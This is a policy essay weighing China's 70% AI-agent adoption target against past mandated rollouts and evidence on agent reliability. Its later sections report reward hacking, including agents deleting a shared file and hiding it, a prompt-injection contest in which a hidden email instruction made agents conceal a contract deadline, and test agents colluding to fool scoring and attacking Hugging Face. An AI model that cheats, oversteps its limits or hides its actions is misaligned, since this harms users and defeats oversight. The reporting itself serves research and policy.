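These targets changed what governments did. From 2011 to 2019, China's reported growth stayed within about half a point of the national target almost every year, according to SCCEI's *How China’s GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*. Chang et al. (2025) found that regions falling short increased infrastructure spending, land sales and borrowing. Over-optimistic targets added debt worth 14% of GDP in those years, and growth figures became a less reliable guide to company revenue and household demand. Some officials reported false numbers, and MacroPolo counted seven provinces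 caught overstating their GDP by 10% or more within five years. Still, Chen found evidence in data on Chinese manufacturers that pressure on officials also reached firms and produced some real growth.

A penetration rate can't grow in quite the same way, because raising 70% by 63% would give 114%. Officials could still raise the rate towards 100% or bring the deadline forward. The evidence so far is mixed. Chongqing kept the national 90%, while two UAE government bodies raised their goal from 50% to 75%. In China, the gap between targets at different levels of government also shrank sharply after 2014, when Xi Jinping told officials that growth would count for less in their evaluations. If adopting agents matters little for officials' promotion, the 70% target may reach county governments unchanged.

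Adding a minimum safety score might not fix the incentives. *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, by Cao, Weng and colleagues, studies daily air quality in Chinese cities with minimum clean-air targets. It finds that air quality worsened significantly once officials were certain of meeting the target for the period. A mayor with a safety minimum for agents could likewise stop checking them once sure of passing.

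### Electric cars: fraud, then falling costs

China's early subsidies for electric vehicles had a similar counting problem. In September 2016, the finance ministry named five bus makers that had claimed about 1 billion yuan in improper subsidies, in some cases by registering buses they hadn't finished building. The ministry demanded the money back and cut off the firms' subsidies, and the worst offender lost its right to make vehicles. The government then required most vehicles bought by organisations to travel 30,000 kilometres before it would pay. This stopped manufacturers from collecting subsidies for unfinished buses, though they might still have qualified by running up the distance on buses nobody wanted.

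The same industry also provides the best evidence that supporting a technology early can make it much cheaper. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studied electric car batteries, whose cost fell by more than 90% in a decade. It used sales and prices from 13 countries between 2013 and 2020 to estimate how much suppliers saved through experience making batteries, apart from savings due to general technical progress, larger factories and cheaper materials. Each time a supplier doubled its total output, this experience cut its costs by 9.2%, so a battery that cost $10,000 to make would cost about $8,245 after two doublings.

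This learning explains 42% of the fall in costs over the period, according to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. It also made subsidies for car buyers more effective. Subsidies alone would have added 0.83 million sales, and learning alone 2.83 million. Together they added 6.06 million, because higher sales lowered costs, which raised sales further.

China's electric car technology was fairly close to ready when large subsidies arrived. Its battery and electric drive research was about ten years behind Japan's in 2000 but less than two years behind by 2005, according to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2016 China restricted subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. The rule raised prices for Chinese buyers at first but helped local firms learn. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues estimate that the same rule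 would have harmed China overall if it had come five years later.

It is unclear how far agents will follow this pattern. A battery maker learns from every battery it makes and can pass the savings on to all its customers. A company that installs a purchasing agent learns mostly about its own suppliers and procedures. The agent's developer could learn from thousands of such companies, but only if they report what went wrong. Even then, experience may not lower costs. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found no sign that it did so in Chinese shipyards, which were building mature types of ship and had less left to learn.

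### What defenders of targets get right

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a survey by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, is among the most influential recent defences of state support for particular industries. They argue that newer studies, which have better comparison groups, are more favourable to such support than older ones were. The usual reasons for it include benefits that a firm can't keep for itself and investments that pay off only if several firms make them together.

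Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that battery suppliers capture only a minor share of the gains from their own learning, so without support they would make too few batteries. Xing, Liu and Zhang credit the growth of China's electric car industry to the combination of competition and policy, including public investment in chargers. Few people will buy an electric car without chargers nearby, which leaves companies little reason to build chargers. A government can break this deadlock by committing to both cars and chargers, and a public target may help convince investors that customers will come.

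The targets can also be defended even if they are wasteful. In Asia Global Institute's *China's Innovation Drive* (2026), Yuen Yuen Ang, who led the patent study, calls China's approach to innovation "spray and pray". On this view, the government tolerates a high failure rate because a few real champions can justify it. This is a reasonable way to judge support for producers, since one excellent battery maker can supply millions of cars. It works less well for a target that covers users. If 70% of firms install agents and most of them gain nothing, one factory that gains a lot doesn't make up for the rest, although their spending might help a strong agent developer to emerge.

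### Two American mandates

US laws have forced industries to adopt new technology, with very different results. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers protested that they couldn't meet these deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted a one-year delay in 1973 but set interim limits, and most 1975 models met them with a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress postponed the final limits again, and cars met most of them around 1981.

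The catalytic converter wasn't a new idea, but leaded petrol ruined converters. Carmakers couldn't rely on them until filling stations sold unleaded fuel, and stations had little reason to sell it before cars with converters arrived. The EPA solved this by ordering larger stations to stock unleaded petrol from mid-1974, much as defenders of industrial policy would recommend. It also tested cars before allowing their sale. Ford had to pay $7 million in penalties in 1973 for carrying out unauthorised maintenance on its test cars.

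In 2007 Congress tried to do the same for cellulosic biofuel, made from grasses, wood and crop waste instead of corn kernels. It required fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022. Hardly anyone could make the fuel at a commercial scale. The EPA had to lower the requirement if production would fall short, so it cut the 2010 figure to 6.5 million gallons and kept cutting in later years. For 2022 it required 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original goal, and most of that was gas from landfills and farms rather than the liquid fuel Congress had in mind.

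The EPA was still too hopeful for a while. In 2013 a federal court threw out its 2012 requirement because the agency had leaned towards a high forecast to encourage the industry. Refiners had faced a bill for failing to buy fuel that didn't exist, which did little to help chemists find a cheap way to break down wood.

### Four conditions for a workable target

These cases suggest that a target works best when it measures something close to the real goal, the technology is nearly ready, the date or amount can change, and false reports bring penalties.

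| Programme | Measure close to goal? | Technology nearly ready? | Could the date or amount move? | Penalty for false reports? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ships | For output, not profit | Yes | Not tested, met early | Unclear | Large output, poor return |
| Chinese patents | No | Varied by invention | Measure changed after about 15 years | Weak | Many patents, lower quality |
| Chinese electric vehicles | Poor at first, then better | Nearly | Yes | Yes, from 2016 | Fraud, then much cheaper batteries |
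| US car emissions | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Converters, after delays |
| US cellulosic biofuel | Fairly | No | Yes | Yes | A small fraction of the goal |

The biofuel target met most of the conditions and still failed, so flexibility and honest reporting don't make up for a technology that isn't ready. They did limit the damage, since refiners never had to pay for the 16 billion missing gallons. The patent targets failed because of what they measured. The four conditions are drawn from the same few cases they explain, so they are sensible questions to ask but haven't been tested as a rule.

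The weakest part of China's 70% target is its measure. Even if officials settle what the 70% is a share of, a penetration rate measures use rather than benefit. This makes it more like the patent count than the emission limits, which an inspector could check by measuring a car's pollution on a test bench.

Agents that draft orders or route boxes are much closer to ready than agents for long tasks, which the researcher Zhong Xinlong considers too unreliable. A target that firms can meet by using agents for the easier jobs is more like the catalytic converter target. One that required agents to run whole departments by 2027 might be more like the biofuel target.

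The date could move fairly easily, since the State Council set no penalty for missing it. But the 2030 rate doesn't depend on how well agents perform in 2027, so poor performance would not automatically slow anything down. A local official hoping for promotion may not want to be the first to ask for a delay.

Penalties for false reporting are harder to assess. China's statistics law prohibits officials from falsifying data, but it is difficult to prove that a county inflated its penetration rate when nobody has defined the rate.

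Local governments could improve agent vouchers fairly cheaply by borrowing from the electric vehicle programme. They could pay part of each voucher at the start and the rest only after the agent has done a set amount of real work, such as 1,000 purchase orders that an auditor can match to deliveries. This would make relabelled scripts and abandoned pilots less profitable. It would also reward a firm for running an agent that makes expensive mistakes, so the auditor would need to count those mistakes too.

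## Studies of past rollouts under deadline: what happened to safety

The studies of ships, patents and cars didn't count injuries or breakdowns. There is better evidence on both from home insulation in Australia, smart meters in Britain and electronic records in American hospitals, all of which spread quickly under government pressure. A fourth programme, China's limits on accidental deaths, shows what can happen when a government sets a numerical target for safety itself.

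### Home insulation in Australia

In February 2009 Australia's government offered to pay for ceiling insulation in existing homes. It wanted to reach 2.7 million homes by the end of 2011 and, more urgently, to create jobs during the global financial crisis. The figure was a target rather than a quota because missing it carried no stated penalty, but officials were under heavy pressure to move fast. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the government's coordinator-general told the environment department to reduce red tape and start work as soon as possible. The department had wanted a five-year rollout, partly because it was short of staff and adequate computer systems. The government refused because that would have been too slow to meet its stimulus objective.

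At first, householders claimed the money themselves. From July 2009 the government paid installers directly, with no limit on how many claims an installer could make. Demand peaked at almost two and a half times the expected level, and an industry of about 200 firms grew to 10,834. Supervisors needed experience, a trade qualification or training, but the workers they sent into roofs needed none of these. The department expected householders to check the work, although most had paid nothing and few could easily inspect it.

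Four insulation installers died, three from electric shocks and one from heat exhaustion. The Senate committee's *Other issues affecting program outcomes* (Parliament of Australia, 2010) describes how slowly the rules changed after the first death, on 14 October 2009. A ban on metal staples, which can pierce a cable and electrify foil insulation, took effect on 2 November. A written risk assessment became compulsory for every job on 1 December. Compulsory training for all installers began on 12 February 2010, a week before the government closed the programme. The department never required installers to turn off the power, although the manufacturer of the foil the first victim was installing recommended doing so.

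The department had several warnings. Electrical contractors wrote to the government in early 2009 about unskilled labour and about insulation placed too close to hot downlights. The department's risk assessment that April listed 18 extreme or high risks. New Zealand had left foil insulation out of a similar scheme, partly because three people had died fitting it under floors in 2007.

Inspections were meant to catch bad work, but most started only in mid-August, six weeks into the main phase. By November the department had more problems than it could handle. By March 2010 inspectors had checked 13,808 roofs and found faults in about 29%, ranging from minor quality issues to serious danger. The Senate committee cited a set of 15,000 inspections, in which 7.6% of homes had fire hazards. Inspectors had partly targeted firms with bad records, so the share across all homes was probably lower.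 Even after halving the rate, the committee estimated that about 38,000 homes had fire hazards.

Far fewer homes had fires. The committee counted 174 by June 2010, and Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* later gave a total of 224. That is roughly one fire for every 200 estimated hazards, so inspections could have given a much earlier warning than fires did.

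A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Ian Hanger, concluded in 2014 that the four deaths were preventable. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) reports that the commission found seven significant failings, including the conflict between insulating homes and stimulating the economy, relaxed training rules, late auditing and a department ill-equipped for a programme of this size. Some critics think Hanger blamed the wrong government. John Menadue argues in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* that safety was the responsibility of Australia's states. Even if he is right, the federal government created far more work than state agencies seem to have had the staff to supervise.

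### Did each installation become more dangerous?

Ceiling insulation had always caused some fires, and manufacturers argued that more installations would cause more of them. To judge the effect of the rush, we need the number of fires per 100,000 homes, but estimates of that rate differ enormously.

| Method | Before the programme | Under the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All insulation fires, divided by new installations | 131 | 16 |
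| Fires within a year of installation | 47 | 14 |
| The same, counting new houses as installations | 15 | 14 |
| Yearly fires in insulation more than a year old | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The first row comes from an early comparison that Scott Steel made for Crikey, an Australian news site. Before the programme, about 65,000 homes a year got insulation, and there were about 85 insulation fires a year. The programme had 197 fires from 1.21 million installations. The comparison isn't fair, because many of the 85 earlier fires may have started in the roughly 4 million homes that already had insulation.

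Steel later published a four-step calculation, also in Crikey, that used data from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to separate fires in new insulation from fires in old insulation.

1. Before the programme, insulated homes had 2.83 fires per 100,000 a year, from new and old insulation together.
2. From March 2010, the homes insulated before the programme had 2.06. All of their insulation was by then more than a year old.
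3. The difference of about 0.76 should represent fires in new insulation. Across 4.33 million homes, it comes to 33 fires a year.
4. About 70,000 homes a year had been getting insulation, so the earlier rate was 33.1 / 70,000, or 47.3 per 100,000.

Under the programme, 154 fires started within a year of installation in 1,108,151 homes, a rate of 13.9 per 100,000. Steel concluded that the programme was more than three times as safe as the industry it replaced.

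This comparison is better than the first but still shaky. The figure of 33 fires is inferred from a small gap between two averages, both of which vary by chance. With so few fires, chance could put the earlier rate anywhere from about 10 to 85 per 100,000, a range that includes the programme's 13.9. Steel's figure of 70,000 also leaves out new houses. Builders insulated about 150,000 of these a year, according to the notes to the Senate committee's report. If the 33 fires include those in new houses, the earlier rate falls to about 15 per 100,000, almost the same as the programme's.

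CSIRO compared only insulation that had been in place for at least a year. It found almost no difference, as the blog Grog's Gamut (2011) reported. But 43% of the programme's fires started within ten days of installation, and the comparison excluded them.

The Senate committee concluded in 2010 that nobody could tell from the available figures whether the rate had risen or fallen. CSIRO's later data make a fall look somewhat more likely than a rise, but the threefold improvement is much less certain than Steel suggested.

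The total number of fires clearly rose. A year of installations before the programme led to an estimated 33 fires within twelve months, while the programme's installations led to 154, nearly five times as many. On Steel's figures, installations rose about 16-fold and the fire rate per installation fell to 0.29 of its earlier level, so fires increased by a factor of about 4.6 (16 × 0.29). Counting new houses changes both factors but gives the same increase in fires. Fire brigades have to plan for the total, although the rate is the relevant figure for a householder offered free insulation.

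The deaths are even harder to compare. There were four in about 1.1 million installations. At that rate, the earlier pace of 70,000 installations a year would lead to about one death every four years, so several years without a death before 2009 would be weak evidence that the industry was safer then.

### British smart meters

A smart meter sends readings to the energy supplier automatically. Britain's government wanted one in every home by 2020, and suppliers had to take "all reasonable steps" to install them by the end of that year, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out smart meters* (2018). Suppliers later had yearly installation targets, which were quotas because the energy regulator, Ofgem, could penalise a supplier that fell short. In 2023 six suppliers paid £10.8 million in total for missing their 2022 targets.

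Second-generation meters first arrived in July 2017, more than three years late. Suppliers couldn't wait for them without falling behind, so they kept installing first-generation meters. The National Audit Office found that they had installed 12.5 million of these by 2018, against a planned 5.4 million. It attributed the extra 7.1 million to the government's wish "to speed up the programme" (quoted in Watt-Logic, 2018).

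Most first-generation smart meters lost their smart functions when the household switched supplier, so they still measured energy but did not send readings to the new supplier. Some customers were locked into more expensive deals, according to City A.M.'s *Smarting*. These failures concern reliability rather than injury, but they show how a deadline can lead to widespread use of a version that engineers already know is unfinished.

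The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023), as reported by The Independent, found that 57% of British meters were smart by March 2023, but about 9% of those, or three million, weren't working as intended. So about 52% of all meters were both smart and working properly. The early rush explains only part of the 9%, which also includes other faults, such as poor signal.

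It is still debatable whether Britain should have waited. Households that didn't switch supplier had several years of use from their first-generation meters, and engineers have since restored the smart functions of many of these meters by moving them onto the national network remotely. But in 2018 the audit office doubted that the first-generation meters would ever match the second generation, so suppliers were installing millions of them before anyone knew whether they could be fixed.

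### Electronic records in American hospitals

The HITECH Act of 2009 paid US hospitals to use certified electronic health records in approved ways. From 2015 it cut payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to hospitals that didn't. The law set no national percentage, but each hospital faced something close to a quota. Government surveys found that the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Looser definitions give higher figures. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) found that only 3.5% of patients in its 2011 data from six states went to hospitals with no electronic records at all.

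Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, compared the number of electronic functions in each hospital with its 30-day death rate, using data from 2008 to 2013. Each function that a hospital already had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, but this difference shrank by 0.09 points a year as the functions matured. Each function added during the period was associated with a fall in the death rate of 0.21 points a year.

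For example, a hospital with five functions in 2008 would start with a death rate 0.55 points higher than a similar hospital with none. A year later the gap would be 0.10 points, and after about 15 months it would disappear.

Death rates were higher with the electronic record functions that hospitals had before the HITECH Act, but fell with the functions added during the rush to adopt them. Rapaport (2018), in *Switch to Electronic Health Records Tied to Fewer Hospital Deaths*, was therefore only partly right to report that deaths may rise at first and fall later. The older systems may have been immature, or hospitals that digitised early may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Hospitals that added functions quickly may also have been improving their care for other reasons.

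The gains were mainly in smaller and non-teaching hospitals. UCSF (2018) reports the researchers' explanation that large teaching hospitals were already working on quality and had less room to improve.

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) looked for short-term harm at 17 hospitals that each introduced a new records system on a single day. They compared patients in the 90 days before and after the switch with patients at 399 other hospitals in the same regions. Deaths, readmissions and safety incidents didn't change significantly. Seventeen hospitals are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result makes a disaster at switch-over unlikely.

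Hospitals that adopted earlier, without the deadline, had similar results. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) studied 708 hospitals between 2000 and 2007 and found slightly lower 30-day mortality in the two years after adoption. A later review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, combined many studies and found about 5% lower odds of death with electronic records. The HITECH rush therefore doesn't seem to have caused many deaths, although these studies don't directly compare hospitals that rushed with those that didn't.

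The payments created a reason to cheat on certification. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large software vendor, agreed to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had obtained its certificate falsely. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code. According to the department, the company typed the 16 codes needed for the test into its software, so it could pass without meeting that requirement. The settlement didn't determine liability.

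### China's death ceilings

From 2004, China's central government gave each province yearly "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, including coal mine accidents. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. Unlike the other three programmes, this one set a limit on harm rather than a target for adoption.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined how close reported deaths came to each ceiling. If a province with a ceiling of 100 deaths reports honestly, its count should be 102 about as often as 98. Instead, reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings and dropped off sharply above them. Better safety work could lower deaths, but it couldn't easily stop them at exactly the permitted number, so Fisman and Wang took the sharp drop as a sign of manipulation.

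The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also tied local officials' promotions to safety. That fall could be a mix of fewer actual deaths and false reporting. The clustering shows that there was some manipulation, but not how much of the fall was false.

A government worried about its agent target could add a similar limit, such as no more than ten serious agent incidents per province per year. Officials would find it easier to stay under this than under a ceiling on deaths, because they could argue about what counts as serious. Even fire counts depend on definitions. The Australian National Audit Office counted smouldering or smoking insulation as a "fire incident", and a narrower definition would have lowered the count without making any roof safer. A county could similarly call an agent's unauthorised payment a clerical error. To check this,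 auditors would need records that the officials don't control, such as bank reports and insurance claims.

### What carries over to agents

A clerk who gives a new purchasing agent the finance director's login because that is quickest is much like an untrained insulation installer. The Senate committee thought Australia's key mistake was arguably requiring training only for supervisors. A company could repeat it by teaching only its head of IT about least privilege. With software, unlike home insulation, the vendor can remedy this by giving every new agent narrow access by default.

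The problem of immature versions applies in part to agents. Replacing the model inside an agent is much easier than replacing a meter, but the systems and jobs arranged around the agent are harder to change. First-generation meters seemed fine until customers switched supplier, and an agent could likewise work well until the company changes vendor or has to deal with another company's agents. China issued its technical documents on how agents connect only in May 2026, so companies that bought agents earlier may face this problem.

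Late detection could be worse with agents. A roof fire is obvious, but a company may not notice until the end of the month that its agent has paid the wrong supplier, and it may never notice a leak of customer records. Britain's recent insulation programme shows that faults in buildings can also go unnoticed for a long time. Specification Online's *Abject failure of govt insulation scheme leaves households financially exposed, MPs warn* (2026) reports that auditors found defects in 98% of the external wall insulation installed up to January 2025. More than 30,000 homes had defects. One advantage of agents is that a company can log every action they take, whereas Australian inspectors had checked only a little over 1% of the roofs in their country's programme by March 2010. But logs help only if someone checks them, and staff who are rushing to meet a deadline may not.

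Agents should also fail less often as companies learn their faults, but perhaps less steadily than in hospitals. Hospital staff could spend years learning the faults of one records system. If a vendor replaces an agent's model every few months, some of what a company has learned about the old model no longer applies.

The failure rate also has to fall quickly to keep the total number of failures from rising. If the share of Chinese enterprises using agents rose from 40% to 70%, and each used its agents as much as before, the failure rate would have to fall by more than 40% to keep the total level.

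The biggest difference between agents and the earlier technologies is that many agents can fail at once. Insulation fires mostly happened one house at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. Now suppose all the companies use the same agent, and the 1% is the chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it everywhere at once. Then no company will have a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 will have one in the remaining year. The average rate is the same in both cases, but several good years are much weaker evidence of safety in the second.

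Foil insulation was the closest thing to a shared flaw in the Australian programme. About 50,000 homes had it, and the government had to offer each one an inspection. An AI agent's vendor might fix a flaw for 50,000 customers overnight, although the fix wouldn't recover money already stolen. An update can also spread a new fault to all of them just as quickly. Vendors can reduce that risk by sending each update to a small share of customers first and checking for problems.

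## How often agents fail, in tests and in use

Agent failures are hard to count because "failure" covers at least four different events. Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent to order forty laptops. The agent may stop halfway because a supplier's website won't load, or it may order the wrong model. It may also split the order into forty small ones to get around a spending limit, or pay a fraudster who hid instructions in an email it read. The company would probably notice the first failure the same day, but it might take weeks to notice the others.

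### Unfinished and wrong work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that covers the first two kinds of failure together. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

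The success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but the share of projects that fell short dropped only from 97.5% to 58.7%. The rise in successes matters more to a company that checks everything before using it, because a rejected draft does little harm, while a company that sends an agent's work straight to customers should care more about how many projects still fall short. Freelance projects are also harder than most jobs that a cautious company would give an agent first, so the 58.7% failure rate is a poor guide to how often agents would fail at routine stationery orders.

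### The same task many times

A purchasing agent has to get the same kind of order right every week, so a company needs to know whether one success predicts the next. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives formulas for estimating both from *n* runs with *c* successes:

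pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include at least one success. Its pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or about 47%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 100% figure to a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time.

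*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them, but its score for succeeding every time was 17.60%. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested models on auditing tasks over eight runs.

| Test | Model | Succeeds in one run | Succeeds in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |
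| Auditing, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Auditing, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

The drop from one run to many is large, but much smaller than chance would produce. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 58.31% chance of success on every run of every business task, it would succeed on all 20 runs of a task about once in 48,000 tries. Its actual score over 20 runs was 46.89%. It must therefore be almost certain to succeed on some tasks and likely to fail on many others.

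This is encouraging for staged deployment, because a company can run each type of order twenty times and hand over only those its agent handles dependably. But the results don't transfer well from one kind of work to another. The same model scored 47% over twenty runs of business tasks and only 13% over eight runs of auditing.

Coding tests show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores for succeeding in at least one of three runs were two to three times as high as scores for succeeding in all three. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best score for succeeding in all three runs was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5.

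In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated identical tasks and also checked whether agents cope with rephrased requests and broken tools, whether their stated confidence matches their results, and how bad their mistakes are. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Newer models have come out since, but the 2026 tests above suggest the gap persists.

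Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still get a high average. For a company deciding whether its agent may change suppliers' bank details, the rate of catastrophic failures matters more than the average.

### Breaking rules to finish

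Researchers say an agent is "reward hacking" when it gets a good score by cheating, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that its user set. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

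OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small gaps between the best models could be due to chance, but the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A company's choice of model may therefore affect this kind of failure more than anything in its adoption plan, and an adoption target that only counts agents does not take that choice into account.

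Gray Swan designed these scenarios to reveal cheating, so the 62.8% rate should not be expected in ordinary purchase orders. Tests can also miss cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an automated monitor that reads each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but it gives a similar warning.

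The rate of cheating that researchers find can vary widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cyber security tasks. When no rule prohibited cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs it examined from a similar test.

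### Hijacking by an attacker

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a supplier's email. The agent can't reliably tell these instructions from its user's, and may carry them out with all the permissions its user gave it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues organised a public contest to measure how often such attacks succeed, and reported it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer, and using tools for jobs such as shopping and finance.

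To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing message contained instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate gives limited protection, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and would almost certainly succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes in the contest rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Some attack strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios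 and against several families of models.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for this kind of attack, since contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real fraudster would have to guess both. The results also don't measure how many attacks an ordinary company faces, so nobody can calculate a purchasing agent's yearly risk from the 0.5% figure.

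Newer models remain vulnerable. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injections and 99.99% for resisting direct ones, as Cross reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that buys laptops, because it has to read outside emails and websites.

Gray Swan's newest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates against individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Gray Swan uses these contests to collect attacks typed by the user as well as hidden ones, so these rates may not be for prompt injection alone. The original injection contest has also continued, with rounds up to August 2026 and scenarios that include destroyed data and unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical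 Report* (2026). Its organisers have since moved on to a contest against agents in commercial products, which should better show how well a vendor's other defences work.

### Agents at work

Tests put agents in difficult situations on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined ordinary use, in a sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an email. The calls came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

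These findings are fairly reassuring, but the study has limitations. Anthropic's own model classified each action in isolation. A person might have checked the work later without appearing in the data, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can often undo a mistake, so the share of irreversible actions could rise as agents spread to payments and medical records. The study measured what agents did and who supervised them, but not how often they failed.

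People took some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex, which is close to the opposite of what the six allied agencies recommend. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring harder tasks.

Incident collections are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers public complaints about agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of its 3,607 reports as harmless and 3.4% (121) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Another 17.1% described harm that was difficult to recover from. The most common complaint was overeagerness, where an agent does more than its user asked. In total, 622 reports described destructive actions.

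The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent actions they were drawn from. People are more likely to post about a serious failure, such as a deleted database, than a minor one, and they can't post about a leak they never noticed. If the number of reports doubled next year, the cause could be worse agents, more agents or more people knowing about the website. The collection is useful for learning what goes wrong, but a government couldn't use it to judge whether an adoption target had made agents less safe.

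### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented serious incident began in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cyber security tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the scoring system. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the scoring worked, rather than the answers.

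The incident started with the first kind of failure, tasks that the agents couldn't finish, and turned into the third. The tasks were about hacking and ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so a purchasing agent that can't find a supplier is very unlikely to do anything similar. But the 700 agents shared ideas and divided up the work, so they could do things that none of them could have done alone. A risk assessment that multiplies a small chance per agent by the number of agents would miss this.

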